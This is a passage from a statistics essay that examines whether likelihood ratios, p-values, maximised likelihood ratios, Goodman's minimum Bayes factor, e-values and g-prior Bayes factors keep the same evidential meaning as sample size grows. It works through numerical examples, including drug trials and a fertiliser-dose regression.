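This proportion is about 1% if half the drugs are useless, 8% if nine tenths are, and 91% if 999 in 1,000 are. Larger trials cannot reduce these figures. For a likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses, however, the proportion falls to zero as trials get larger. In the standard example, if nine tenths of the drugs are useless, they produce 0.65% of the ratios of 32 or more in trials with 100 measurements, and about 4 in 10 million in trials with 400.

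Bickel (2018), in *Statistical inference optimized with respect to the observed sample*, similarly calls a measure of evidence "interpretable" if its probability of misleading evidence goes to zero as the sample grows. He adds that the p-value cannot be interpreted as a level of evidence without considering the sample size, because its distribution under H0 does not change as the sample grows. This comes close to equating his requirement with sample size invariance.

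As with consistency, though, a measure can meet his requirement without being invariant, and vice versa. Suppose we multiply the p-value by n and count a result of 0.01 or less as strong evidence. The chance of such a result under H0 is 0.01/n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the new measure meets Bickel's requirement. But it is not invariant. For positive results in the standard example, a value of exactly 0.01 gives a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of H1 with 4 measurements, about 1,000 in favour of H1 with 100, and about 2,600 in favour of H0 with 400.

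In the opposite case, a researcher always calculates the likelihood ratio from the first 16 measurements and ignores the rest. Anyone who learns only that this ratio is 8 should multiply the odds by 8, however many measurements the researcher ignored. The measure is invariant, but it gives misleading evidence 2.1% of the time even in a study of a million people. The probability of a misleading ratio of 8 or more also stays at 2.1% when researchers use larger samples to look for smaller effects, if H1 is always two standard errors from 0.

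However, Bickel's observation about the p-value can help prove that it is not invariant. Under the strong reading, the probability density of each value of an invariant measure under H1, divided by its density under H0, must be the same at every sample size. If the distribution under H0 is also the same at every sample size, as the p-value's is, then the distribution under H1 must be too, and a larger study would be no better at detecting an effect. Larger studies do detect effects more often, so the p-value cannot be invariant. With an invariant measure, larger studies can detect effects more often only if the measure's distribution under H0 changes with the sample size, as the likelihood ratio's does.

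### Choosing the alternative after seeing the data

The proof of the 1/k limit requires the researcher to choose H1 before seeing the data. Mayo objects to the law of likelihood mainly because it does not require this. A researcher can therefore search for a hypothesis that fits the data, and will often find one with a large likelihood ratio even when H0 is true. Mayo argues that judging evidence requires asking how easily the method would have produced such a result if the claim were false, which is also the idea behind severity. The likelihood ratio leaves this out because it uses only the data that occurred.

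In one of Mayo's examples, someone tastes three cups of tea and guesses right twice, then wrong. This sequence has probability 1/8 if the taster has no ability, and probability 1 if the taster was bound to be right on the first two cups and wrong on the third. The likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of the second hypothesis and, as with the trick decks, any other result would have favoured a hypothesis made to fit it just as strongly. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

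The 1/k proof fails here because the likelihoods in the numerator come from different hypotheses. Each of the eight possible sequences has probability 1 under the hypothesis made to fit it. These probabilities add up to 8 instead of 1, so the proof only shows that the probability of a ratio of 8 or more is at most 8/8, or 1.

Mayo also describes an example by Allan Birnbaum, a statistician who had once favoured the likelihood approach. It works like the trick decks, but with 100 numbers instead of 52 cards and one alternative for each number. The likelihood ratio therefore always favours some alternative over H0 by 100 to 1. If we name one alternative in advance and H0 is true, the chance of getting such a ratio for that alternative is only 1%, which is the maximum the limit allows.

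Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, disputes that Birnbaum's example is a counterexample. In a comment on the Error Statistics blog, he argued that the law of likelihood applies only to hypotheses within the same statistical model, which excludes hypotheses that the observed result "had to happen". Another commenter asked what would stop someone enlarging the model to include them. Lew's restriction works well for the tea taster if the model assumes a constant probability of a correct guess. It is harder to apply to Birnbaum's example, where a single parameter indexes all 101 hypotheses.

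Statisticians had a similar dispute at a 1959 forum organised around the Bayesian Leonard Savage. Peter Armitage, an expert on sequential medical trials, objected that readers will be misled if they don't know that a researcher deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from H0. Savage answered by citing the 1/k limit, which applies to two hypotheses fixed in advance. Mayo calls this a "sleight of hand", because Armitage was concerned with testing a mean of 0 against every other mean. Barnard, who had taught Savage that the reason for stopping doesn't matter, said at the forum that he now believed this only for point alternatives named in advance.

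### Royall's and Goodman's reply

Royall separates three questions: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the data as evidence about two hypotheses. In his view, prior probabilities help answer the first, error rates help answer the second, and only the likelihood ratio answers the third. The probability of misleading evidence is useful for deciding how large a study to run, but it doesn't alter the evidence after the study. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) follows him and warns physicists not to calculate this probability from an observed ratio and report it with the result. For hypotheses made to fit the data, Royall appeals to prior beliefs, as he does for the trick deck.

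Goodman took a similar position in a 1999 article, objecting to adjusting p-values for the number of comparisons or looks at the data because these are "considerations that have nothing to do with the data". The blog post *philosophy laden meta statistics is the new technical activism* (2016) quotes this objection and argues that, for an error statistician, they have a lot to do with the data.

Mayo gives three reasons for rejecting the appeal to prior beliefs. The same hypothesis can be plausible whether a researcher named it in advance or found it by searching, so a low prior won't separate the two cases. People also find after-the-fact explanations very convincing, and some medical journals have defended papers whose authors switched outcomes after seeing the data. Finally, she thinks the problem is that the search made the study worse at exposing errors, which the appeal to prior beliefs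 misses. She also asks why likelihoodists cite the 1/k limit as a reassurance if they allow practices that make it fail.

Each side is partly right in the following example. A trial measures ten independent outcomes, with 16 measurements of each. For each outcome, the researcher fixes H1 in advance as a mean of 0.5. The researcher then reports only the largest of the ten likelihood ratios, which is 8, for the seventh outcome. This report is 8 times as probable if the drug affects only the seventh outcome as it is if the drug affects nothing. Royall and Goodman are right that choosing the largest ratio doesn't change this comparison, because the other nine outcomes have the same distribution under both hypotheses.

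But most readers want to know whether the drug does anything. If it affects exactly one of the ten outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one, the same report is only 1.3 times as probable as it would be if the drug did nothing. With 100 measurements per outcome, a drug that affected one of the other nine outcomes would almost certainly have produced a ratio above 8 there, so the figure falls to 0.8 and the report slightly favours no effect. To judge whether the drug does anything, a reader who sees only "LR = 8" also needs to know the number of outcomes and the sample size.

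This example doesn't settle Mayo's first point, which is about one specific hypothesis. She would still give the claim about the seventh outcome less credit because it came from a search, while Royall would not. They disagree about whether evidence depends on how well a study could have exposed an error, and the arithmetic alone can't resolve that.

### Which hypotheses the limit covers

The next table gives the probability of reporting a ratio of 8 or more when H0 is true for every outcome. This probability rises as the researcher gets more freedom to choose H1. The "best-fitting mean" can be positive or negative.

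| How the researcher chooses H1 | Probability of LR ≥ 8 under H0 |
|---|---|
| Mean of 0.5, fixed in advance, 16 measurements | 2.1% |
| Mean of 0.5, fixed in advance, checked after every measurement without end | about 9% |
| Best-fitting mean, fixed sample size | 4.1% |
| Mean of 0.5 for whichever of ten outcomes gives the largest ratio, 16 measurements each | 19% |
| Best-fitting means for ten outcomes combined in one ratio, fixed sample size | 94% |
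| Best-fitting mean, checked after every measurement without end | 100% |

The 1/k limit answers Mayo's objection when H0 and H1 are both simple and the researcher fixes them before seeing the data. It then gives error statisticians a guarantee that holds at every sample size and under every stopping rule. The guarantee extends to a composite H1 if the researcher also fixes its prior in advance, because averaging over the prior makes H1 simple. In the standard example, where H0 is a mean of 0, a researcher who samples until the Bayes factor against H0 reaches 8 has at most a 12.5% chance of ever reaching it if H0 is true.

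The 1/k limit does not apply to the largest of several likelihood ratios, even if the researcher names all the alternatives in advance. With ten alternatives, the limit rises to 10/k, which is useless for k = 8 because it exceeds 1. The average of the ten ratios still satisfies the 1/k limit, because each ratio has an expected value of 1 under H0 and so does their average. A researcher who considers several alternatives named in advance can therefore keep the original limit by reporting the average ratio instead of the largest.

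Choosing the best-fitting mean for one outcome is a less serious problem than Mayo's tea example suggests. The proof doesn't apply, but the 4.1% in the table is still well below 12.5%. Blume and Choi argue from such figures that researchers can consider alternatives suggested by the data without being misled very often. They also consider a trial of up to 500 patients that starts checking after the first 50 and stops if the data favor any beneficial effect over H0 by 20 to 1. Even with as many as 450 looks at the data, the chance of misleading evidence is at most about 5.6%. But they restrict the search to a single parameter, and their conclusion doesn't cover searches across many outcomes or unlimited looks at the data.

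Even the mildest of these searches stops the probability of misleading evidence from falling as the sample grows. If the researcher fixes H1 as a mean of 0.5, the probability of a misleading ratio of 8 or more falls from 2.1% with 16 measurements to 0.2% with 100. If the researcher instead uses the best-fitting mean, the probability is 4.1% with 16, 100 or a million measurements, because that ratio is 8 or more exactly when the two-sided p-value is 0.041 or less.

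## Evidence measures that are functions of the p-value alone

The likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean is the maximised likelihood ratio. In the standard example, it equals the ceiling found earlier for any given z:

maximised LR = exp(z²/2).

This formula does not include n. The two-sided p-value also depends only on the size of z, so p = 0.05 always corresponds to a maximised ratio of 6.8. Anyone who knows one of these numbers can calculate the other without knowing the sample size.

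Wagenmakers (2007), in *A practical solution to the pervasive problems of p values*, says that the p-value can be treated as a measure of evidence only if identical p-values convey identical levels of evidence. In the standard example, two studies have the same p-value if and only if they have the same maximised ratio, so either both measures meet this requirement or neither does. The next table shows a positive result with a maximised ratio of 8 at four sample sizes.

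| Measurements | Best-fitting mean | Maximised LR | LR, mean 0.5 over mean 0 | Bayes factor, standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 8 | below 0.001 | 0.40 |

With 100 measurements, data that give a maximised ratio of 8 favour a mean of 0 over a mean of 0.5 by 10 to 1. The Bayes factors in the last column also fall as the sample grows, changing from favouring H1 to favouring H0. They average over all non-zero means with the same prior at every sample size, so the objection that H1 is now "the mean is not 0" and should not be judged by one particular mean does not apply to them.

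In all four studies, the best-fitting mean makes the data 8 times as probable as a mean of 0 does. But the best-fitting mean is 1.02 in the smallest study and 0.10 in the largest, so the pair of hypotheses being compared differs from study to study.

### Why likelihoodists maximise

The law of likelihood covers only simple hypotheses. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) cites Royall's view that the law does not in general apply to composite ones, and *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) points out that this suits research badly because composite hypotheses are so common there. According to *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015), the most straightforward extension is the maximised likelihood ratio.

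That paper bases the extension partly on the axiom that if the data support a specific hypothesis over H0, and that hypothesis implies a broader one, then the data support the broader one over H0. For example, evidence for "the mean is 0.5" over "the mean is 0" should also be evidence for "the mean is not 0".

This principle is attractive, but Bayes factors with a fixed prior violate it. With 10,000 measurements and p = 0.05, the data favour a mean of 0.0196 over 0 by 6.8 to 1, yet the Bayes factor with a standard normal prior favours 0 over "not 0" by about 15 to 1. The maximised ratio satisfies the principle, but it has the serious drawback that no data can support H0. Some non-zero mean always fits at least about as well as 0, so the ratio never falls below 1.

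*A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) discusses the extended law for trials that search for the right dose of a cancer drug, and identifies another drawback. With two simple hypotheses, everyone's odds change by the same factor. With composite hypotheses, the factor depends on how each person spreads the prior over the parameter values, so no single number gives the change in odds for everybody. The proof of sample size invariance relied on there being such a number. A Bayes factor still gives the change in odds for one stated prior, but a maximised ratio does not, because it has no prior.

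### Goodman's minimum Bayes factor

In *Toward Evidence-Based Medical Statistics*, a pair of articles for physicians, Goodman (1999) proposed replacing the p-value with the Bayes factor. For readers who have only a p-value, he offered a minimum Bayes factor, exp(−z²/2). This is the inverse of the maximised likelihood ratio, with H0 in the numerator. For p = 0.05 it is 0.15, or 1 to 6.8, whether the study had 20 patients or 2,000.

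Goodman meant this number as a bound on the evidence against H0, which no choice of prior under H1 can make stronger. When he taught physicians, the overwhelming majority took p = 0.05 to mean that H0 had at least a 95% probability of being false, and he wanted to correct this mistake. If the prior probability of H0 is 50%, the minimum Bayes factor lowers it to 13%. For it to fall to 5% or lower, the prior probability would have to be 26% or lower.

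One of his examples is a trial of hydrocortisone for chronic fatigue syndrome that had p = 0.06. The paper's discussion section opened by stating that the drug "was associated with an improvement in symptoms", as if this followed directly from the p-value. The minimum Bayes factor for p = 0.06 is 1 to 5.9, which lowers a 50% starting probability for H0 to 15% at the lowest. A reader can do this calculation without knowing how many patients took part.

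The bound holds at every sample size, but the actual evidence can be much weaker. With a standard normal prior, the Bayes factor at p = 0.05 was 1.7 with 10 measurements and 0.22 with 1,000. Treating the bound as the strength of the evidence overstates it by a factor of 4 in the small study and about 30 in the large one.

Goodman reports that perhaps the most powerful early criticism of the p-value was that it ignores the size of the observed effect: a small effect in a large study can have the same p-value as a large effect in a small one. His minimum Bayes factor also ignores effect size. It is 0.15 both for a sample mean of 0.98 from 4 measurements and for a sample mean of 0.044 from 2,000. This would be a serious defect in a measure of evidence, though it is harmless in a bound.

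### Where the maximised ratio and the p-value differ

The maximised ratio is an exact function of the p-value alone only if the standard deviation is known. If we have to estimate it from the same data, as in an ordinary t-test, the maximised ratio becomes (1 + t²/(n − 1))^(n/2), where t is the test statistic that replaces z. A p-value of 0.05 then corresponds to a maximised ratio of 19 for 4 measurements, 9.5 for 10, 8.0 for 20 and 7.0 for 100. The ratio approaches 6.8 as n grows, so in all but small studies it is practically a function of the p-value alone. In small studies it also depends on n, but that does not make it invariant, because it still compares H0 with whatever values happened to fit best.

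More importantly, the p-value depends on the plan of the study. Goodman describes two investigators who each compare treatments A and B in six patients. A does better in the first five and B in the sixth. One investigator had planned to study six patients and gets a one-sided p-value of 0.11. The other had planned to stop as soon as B did better, with a maximum of six patients, and gets 0.03. The maximised ratio is 4.3 for both, because it depends only on the probability of the observed results.

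Likelihoodists would count this as a real advantage, and it is relevant here because Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald define sample size invariance to include the sampling plan. But the example keeps the number of patients fixed at six, so it shows only that the maximised ratio doesn't depend on the investigators' intentions. Its strength could still depend on how many patients they studied.

### E-values as bets

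In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) define an e-value as the value of a non-negative statistic whose expected value under H0 is at most 1. If H0 is composite, this must hold for every distribution that H0 allows. We can think of the e-value as the payoff of a bet that costs one dollar and that the bettor chooses before seeing the data. If H0 is true, the bet makes no profit on average. Vovk and Wang treat a large payoff as a reason to doubt H0.

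The simplest example is an ordinary significance test in the form of a bet that pays 20 dollars if p ≤ 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Under H0 it pays out 5% of the time, so its expected payoff is one dollar.

A likelihood ratio with a simple H0 and an H1 fixed in advance is also an e-value. In the standard example, a researcher who bets on a mean of 0.5 receives a payout in dollars equal to the likelihood ratio for 0.5 over 0.

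Chugg and colleagues count all e-values as sample size invariant because an e-value is an amount of money won in a game, and that interpretation does not depend on the sample size. A bettor who turned one dollar into eight has done equally well against H0 after 20 patients as after 2,000. By the 1/k limit, the chance of doing so if H0 is true is at most 1 in 8 in both cases.

But the 20-dollar bet shows that the same payoff can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on the sample size. A payout of 20 dollars tells the bettor only that the result was significant at 0.05. As calculated earlier, the likelihood ratio that this information gives for a mean of 0.5 over 0 rises from 3.4 with 4 measurements to 20 with 64.

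### Turning a p-value into an e-value

A p-value is not an e-value, but we can convert one into the other with a function that Vovk and Wang call a calibrator. They prove that any decreasing, non-negative function of p will do if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. The reason is that p is uniformly distributed if H0 is true, so this area is the expected payoff. (If large p-values are more common than that, the expected payoff is lower still.) A simple family of calibrators is

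e-value = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes in advance. The area under this curve is exactly 1 for every κ.

The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the same formula. Chugg and colleagues print the exponent as 1 − κ, but this must be a slip, because their version would increase with p and never exceed κ. The bettor would then always lose money, and lose most when the evidence against H0 was strongest.

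With κ = 1/2, the formula becomes 1/(2√p), and p = 0.05 gives an e-value of 2.2. Vovk and Wang also describe two methods that use other values of κ. Averaging the formula over all values of κ gives another valid e-value, but choosing the κ that gives the largest result for the observed p does not. The table compares these numbers with the maximised likelihood ratio for the standard example, at any sample size.

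| p-value | E-value, κ = 1/2 | E-value, averaged over κ | Best κ in hindsight (not an e-value) | Maximised LR (not an e-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 21 | 53 | 224 |

Choosing κ after seeing the p-value is like choosing the best-fitting mean, and Vovk and Wang call the result an overoptimistic upper bound. The maximised likelihood ratio, exp(z²/2), is not an e-value either, because its expected value under H0 is infinite. The ratio cancels the factor exp(−z²/2) in the density of z under H0, which leaves a constant whose integral over all possible values of z is infinite.

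The converted e-values are therefore much more cautious than the maximised ratio, and they satisfy the 1/k limit at every fixed sample size. With κ = 1/2, a payoff of 8 dollars or more requires p ≤ 0.0039. The chance of this under H0 is at most 0.4%, far below the 12.5% that the limit allows. The guarantee doesn't extend to a researcher who converts the p-value again after every measurement and stops at a favourable moment. The e-value for a fixed mean of 0.5 satisfies the limit even in that case.

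### The same payoff from different bets

In the standard example, a converted e-value of 2.2 gives the same information as p = 0.05. The likelihood ratio for a mean of 0.5 over 0 can therefore be anything from 6.8 to almost zero, depending on the sample size. As the sample grows, the payoff and the error guarantee stay constant, but the shift in the odds between two fixed hypotheses changes.

Larger payoffs have the same problem. The next table compares two bets that each paid 8 dollars on a positive result. One was a bet on a mean of 0.5, and the other was converted from a p-value of 0.0039.

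| Measurements | LR, 0.5 over 0, if the bet on 0.5 paid 8 | LR, 0.5 over 0, if the converted p-value paid 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 8 | 43 |
| 100 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 400 | 8 | below 0.000001 |

Defenders of e-values can reply, as defenders of p-values do, that this comparison imposes a likelihoodist standard on a measure meant only to quantify evidence against H0.

However, Chugg and colleagues show that every e-value is at most a likelihood ratio with some implied alternative in the numerator. If the expected payoff under H0 is exactly one dollar, the two are equal. We find the alternative by multiplying the density of the data under H0 by the payoff. For the bet on a mean of 0.5, the implied alternative is a mean of 0.5 at every sample size. For the converted p-value with κ = 1/2, the implied alternative gives p ≤ 0.05 a probability of √0.05, or 22%, at every sample size.

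With any fixed nonzero effect, the chance of p ≤ 0.05 rises with the sample size. If the mean is 0.5, the chance is 17% with 4 measurements and practically 100% with 2,000. For it to stay at 22%, typical effects must be smaller in larger studies. Under the implied alternative, the sample mean is more than 0.58 away from 0 in half of all studies with 4 measurements, and more than 0.026 away in half of those with 2,000. An e-value of 2.2 does multiply the odds of this alternative against H0 by 2.2, but the alternative changes with n, as it does under Bartlett's proposal to make the prior's width proportional to 1/√n.

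The fixed conversion also keeps the payoff from falling below a minimum, which for κ = 1/2 is an e-value of 0.5, at p = 1. If the sample mean is exactly 0 in a study of a million people, a researcher who bet a dollar on a mean of 0.5 has lost almost all of it, but one who converts the p-value still has 50 cents.

Conversion is nevertheless useful for combining studies. Chugg and colleagues imagine a trial with 50 patients and p = 0.1, a result that encourages the boss to pay for another 30 patients. Standard methods for combining p-values are invalid here, because the second batch would not exist if the first had gone differently. Converted e-values can still be multiplied. With κ = 1/2, the first batch gives an e-value of 1.6, and if the second has p = 0.05, it gives 2.2. The product is 3.5, and its inverse, 0.28, is a valid p-value for the two batches together.

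That is weaker evidence than either p-value alone, and Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that converted e-values are usually inefficient. The product would also be 3.5 if the second batch had 3,000 patients and p = 0.05. The bet on a mean of 0.5 would give very different payoffs for those two batches.

### The verdicts on invariance

Chugg and colleagues tabulate whether each measure satisfies each of their 21 criteria. Simple and maximised likelihood ratios, Bayes factors with the analyst's own priors and all e-values satisfy sample size invariance, but the p-value does not. Bayes factors with default priors satisfy it only partly, because such priors can depend on the covariates.

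| Measure | Verdict in the 2026 table | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | fails | passes | fails |
| Likelihood ratio, both hypotheses simple | passes | passes | passes |
| Maximised likelihood ratio | passes | passes | fails |
| Bayes factor, fixed prior | passes | passes | passes |
| E-value converted from a p-value | passes | passes | fails |
| E-value that is a simple likelihood ratio | passes | passes | passes |

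Neither reading produces all the verdicts in the 2026 table. On the weak reading, the p-value should pass too. On the strong reading, the maximised ratio and the converted e-value should fail along with the p-value. No other reading based on strength can separate the three measures, since in the standard example they all carry the same information. Two results with p = 0.05 both have a converted e-value of 2.2, so if they can differ in strength despite having the same p-value, they can also differ in strength despite having the same e-value.

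Chugg and colleagues give almost no separate argument for the maximised ratio, saying only that it is similar to the simple likelihood ratio. But elsewhere in the paper they write that extensions of the likelihood ratio to composite hypotheses, other than Bayes factors and e-values, often "do not preserve the comfortable logic" of the original, and this caution also applies to sample size invariance.

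Their verdict on e-values needs a smaller correction. The table already has one column for properties that all e-values share and another for properties that at least some have, and together they show that only some e-values are consistent. On the strong reading, they should show the same for invariance. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence measured by an e-value depends partly on how the analyst chose to bet, so a reader who sees "e = 8" needs to know which bet produced it.

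## Regression priors computed from the covariates

A Bayes factor has the same meaning at every sample size as long as the prior under H1 stays fixed. Researchers with no firm beliefs about the likely size of an effect often use a default prior, set by a formal rule. In regression, the most popular rule calculates the prior from the covariates, which are the recorded inputs of the study, such as the dose given to each plant. Adding plants can therefore change H1.

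### Regression with one covariate

Suppose that pot number i gets a dose xᵢ of fertiliser and that its plant grows by

yᵢ = βxᵢ + error.

The slope β is the extra growth per unit of dose, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The hypotheses are H0: β = 0 and H1: β ≠ 0. A real analysis would also estimate an intercept, the growth at a dose of zero, but for now we assume we know it and have subtracted it.

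Let S be the sum of the squared doses. The estimated slope is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ divided by S, and its standard error is σ/√S. We therefore learn much more about the slope from pots with large doses. One pot with a dose of 2 adds 4 to S, as much as 400 pots with a dose of 0.1.

Let z be the estimated slope divided by its standard error, and let σ be 1, as in the standard example. If the prior under H1 is normal with mean 0 and variance V, then z has variance 1 under H0 and 1 + VS under H1. The steps we used for a mean now give

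Bayes factor = exp(VSz²/(2(1 + VS))) ÷ √(1 + VS).

For other values of σ, VS/σ² replaces VS. The standard example is the special case in which every xᵢ is 1, so S equals n and the slope is the mean.

### Zellner's g-prior

Setting V to a fixed number such as 1 makes the Bayes factor depend on the covariate's units. Suppose 20 pots get doses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2 grams, and z is 3. With V = 1, the Bayes factor is 14 in favour of an effect. A colleague who records the same doses in milligrams and also sets V to 1 gets a Bayes factor of 60 in favour of no effect. The data are the same, but under the colleague's H1 a typical slope is around 1 per milligram, or 1,000 per gram.

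The econometrician Arnold Zellner proposed a prior in the 1980s that avoids this problem. In the form that is now common, its variance is

V = gσ²n/S,

where g is a number that the researcher chooses. Switching from grams to milligrams makes S a million times larger and V a million times smaller, which is exactly what converting the slope requires. The factor σ² does the same for the units of growth. With g = 1, VS/σ² equals n whatever the doses are, so the Bayes factor has the same formula as for a mean with a standard normal prior. Both colleagues now get 15.9.

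Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian Model Choice with Application to Variable Selection*, make it a formal criterion that the choice of units should not affect Bayesian answers. They admit that many other priors meet this criterion, and add a second argument. Suppose a regression has an intercept and five covariates, but there are only six pots. The regression can fit any six results perfectly, so the results should not count for or against the covariates, and the Bayes factor should be 1. Among normal priors and mixtures of them, only those with the g-prior's pattern of variances and correlations meet this requirement. With a single covariate, the argument does not favor the g-prior, because any prior that is symmetric around zero and scales with σ then meets the requirement.

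Zellner derived the prior from imaginary responses to the same set of doses that the real study uses, as Li and Clyde explain in *Mixtures of g-Priors in Generalized Linear Models* (2015). His formula for the prior variance was gσ²/S, without the n. Since σ²/S is the squared standard error of the slope, the prior's standard deviation is √g standard errors. The usual choice is g = n, which gives the same prior as setting g = 1 in the formula with n. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) describes this prior as containing the information from a single observation in a hypothetical experiment with the same design.

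The g-prior is also convenient. With 15 candidate covariates there are 32,768 possible regressions, too many to choose a separate prior for each by hand. The g-prior requires choosing only one number, g, and a simple formula then gives a Bayes factor for every regression.

Many researchers now average over g instead of fixing it. One reason, given in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Liang, Paulo and colleagues, 2008), is that if we have to estimate σ, a fixed g puts a ceiling on the Bayes factor, even when the data fit a sloping line perfectly. With four pots and Zellner's g set to 4, it cannot exceed 5. A prior that Zellner and Siow proposed in 1980 has no such ceiling, and Liang and colleagues treat it as a g-prior averaged over a distribution for g. A popular package for the statistics program R uses a prior of this kind by default. Averaging over g leaves the factor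 n/S in place, so the problem with changing covariates remains, and we can show it with a fixed g.

### Twenty pots, then twenty-three

De Heide and Grünwald illustrate the problem with a fertiliser experiment. It starts with a row of 20 pots, one at each dose from 0.1 to 2. The researcher plans to add a second row with the same doses. After filling the first three pots of the second row, she looks at the results to decide whether to stop.

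The table gives the prior variance at four points when g = σ = 1 and she fills the second row in order, from the lowest dose to the highest.

| Pots | S | Prior variance | Prior variance, centred doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.70 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| 23 | 28.84 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| 34 | 38.85 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 57.40 | 0.70 | 3.0 |

The first three extra pots increase n by 15% but increase S by only 0.5%, because their doses are so small, so the prior becomes wider. Eleven more pots widen it further, and completing the row returns it to its original width. "The slope is not zero" is a different hypothesis with 20, 23 and 34 pots, because the prior weights the possible slopes differently each time.

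The last column applies when the researcher must estimate an intercept. Liang and colleagues then subtract the average dose from each dose before calculating S. With this change, the prior first narrows and then widens, but it still depends on which pots she has filled.

The effect on the Bayes factor is small here. Suppose z is 2.83 after 23 pots and the doses are not centred. The prior for 40 pots gives a Bayes factor of 10.0, and the prior for 23 pots gives 9.6. The difference matters to a researcher who has decided to stop when the Bayes factor reaches 10, but it would hardly change anyone's opinion of the fertiliser.

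### Which prior should she use?

De Heide and Grünwald consider two remedies. The researcher could always use the prior for the pots she has so far, or she could always use the prior for the largest design she plans.

They test the first remedy against Rouder's simulation, in which each run under H1 begins by drawing a true effect from the prior. In the fertiliser experiment, the prior depends on how many pots there are when the researcher stops. The number of pots depends on how the plants have grown, and simulating their growth requires a slope drawn from the prior. So the simulation can't begin, because the prior isn't known until it has ended. The published version of their paper, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, calls calibration "ill defined" in this case. The researcher can still calculate a Bayes factor each time she looks, but each one uses a different H1.

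The second remedy does allow the simulation. We can draw a slope from the prior for 40 pots and let the researcher stop whenever she likes. De Heide and Grünwald object that more data may become available later, and the slopes already drawn would have come from the wrong prior. If a sponsor pays for 20 more pots at doses of 2.1 to 4, the prior variance for the largest design falls from 0.70 to 0.24, and we have to recalculate every earlier Bayes factor.

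This objection is weaker than the first, because the second remedy keeps H1 fixed if the researcher sticks to her plan. Her Bayes factors then satisfy the strong reading of invariance within her own study. But a colleague with the same 23 pots and the same results, who never planned a second row, would report 9.6 where she reports 10.0, solely because of 17 pots that neither of them has filled.

De Heide and Grünwald also simulated data with fixed, plausible slopes instead of drawing the slopes from the prior. The calculated odds were slightly wrong for a fixed sample size and much further off when the researcher could stop early, whichever remedy she used. These errors are weaker evidence against the g-prior in particular, because they found similar errors with a prior that doesn't depend on the covariates.

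They don't object to the g-prior when the design is fixed in advance, and they grant that it performs well in practice, but they complain that it cannot express beliefs about what the data will look like. The planned doses can reasonably inform the prior, since a researcher who chooses tiny doses may expect a powerful fertiliser and so want a wider prior for the slope. But this doesn't justify changing the prior halfway through a row, because the researcher has learned nothing about the fertiliser by filling three more pots with doses she had always intended to use.

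### Two batches of ten

The changes matter more if a later batch covers a different range of doses. Suppose we measure doses as departures from a standard dose, so they can be negative. The first batch has five observations at x = 1 and five at x = −1. The second has five at x = 3 and five at x = −3. The average dose is zero in both batches, so centring makes no difference. We again take g = σ = 1, and the estimated slope is 0.3 in each batch.

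For the first batch, S is 10 and the prior variance is 10/10 = 1. For all 20 observations, S is 10 + 90 = 100. The standard error of the slope is therefore 0.1, and z is 3. If we keep the prior from the first batch, VS is 100 and the Bayes factor for all the data is

exp(4.5 × 100/101) ÷ √101 = 8.6.

If we recalculate the prior at the end, its variance is 20/100 = 0.2. VS is then 20, and the Bayes factor is

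exp(4.5 × 20/21) ÷ √21 = 15.9.

The second number is larger because the narrower prior gives less weight to slopes such as 1 and −1, which fit the data very badly.

With the fixed prior, analysing the data in stages gives the same answer as analysing them together. The first batch has a Bayes factor of 0.45, slightly favouring H0. After we update the prior with that batch, the second has a Bayes factor of 18.9. Multiplying the unrounded values gives 8.6, which matches the pooled analysis. Pooling the data and recalculating the prior gives 15.9 instead. To reach that figure in stages, the second batch would need a Bayes factor of 35, not 18.9, so an analyst who works in stages will disagree with one who recalculates the prior for the pooled data.

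The next table adds two other ways in which a researcher might analyse the same 20 observations.

| Choice of prior | Prior variance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| From the batch at ±1, then kept | 1 | 8.6 |
| From all 20 observations | 0.2 | 15.9 |
| From the batch at ±3, if it came first, then kept | 0.11 | 17.8 |
| From each batch separately, multiplying the results | 1 and 0.11 | 5.4 |

The order of the batches should not affect the evidence, but reversing it doubles the Bayes factor if the researcher keeps the first prior. The calculation in the last row also wrongly treats the batches as independent under H1, but we would get the same number by multiplying the default Bayes factors from two published papers.

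Chugg and colleagues discuss this failure under accumulation, the criterion that evidence from separate experiments should combine into a total. They say that default Bayes factors only partially meet this criterion when the number of experiments is fixed, because multiplying the Bayes factors from each experiment may not give the same result as pooling the data. The failure is worse if researchers decide whether to run another experiment after seeing the results of the last one. The prior for the first experiment may then depend on how many more will follow, and the Bayes factor may be undefined.

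The same example shows why these Bayes factors fail the strong reading of sample size invariance. Suppose one hypothesis is that the slope comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the other is that the slope is 0. If the first ten observations alone had a default Bayes factor of 15.9, which would require an estimated slope of 0.93, they would multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 15.9. All 20 observations also have a default Bayes factor of 15.9, but they multiply the same odds by only 8.6.

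### Which covariates, and how many

Chugg and colleagues also conclude that invariance fails for regression, because the default prior depends on the covariates "and therefore, implicitly, also on the sample size". The conclusion is right, but the step from covariates to sample size needs qualifying.

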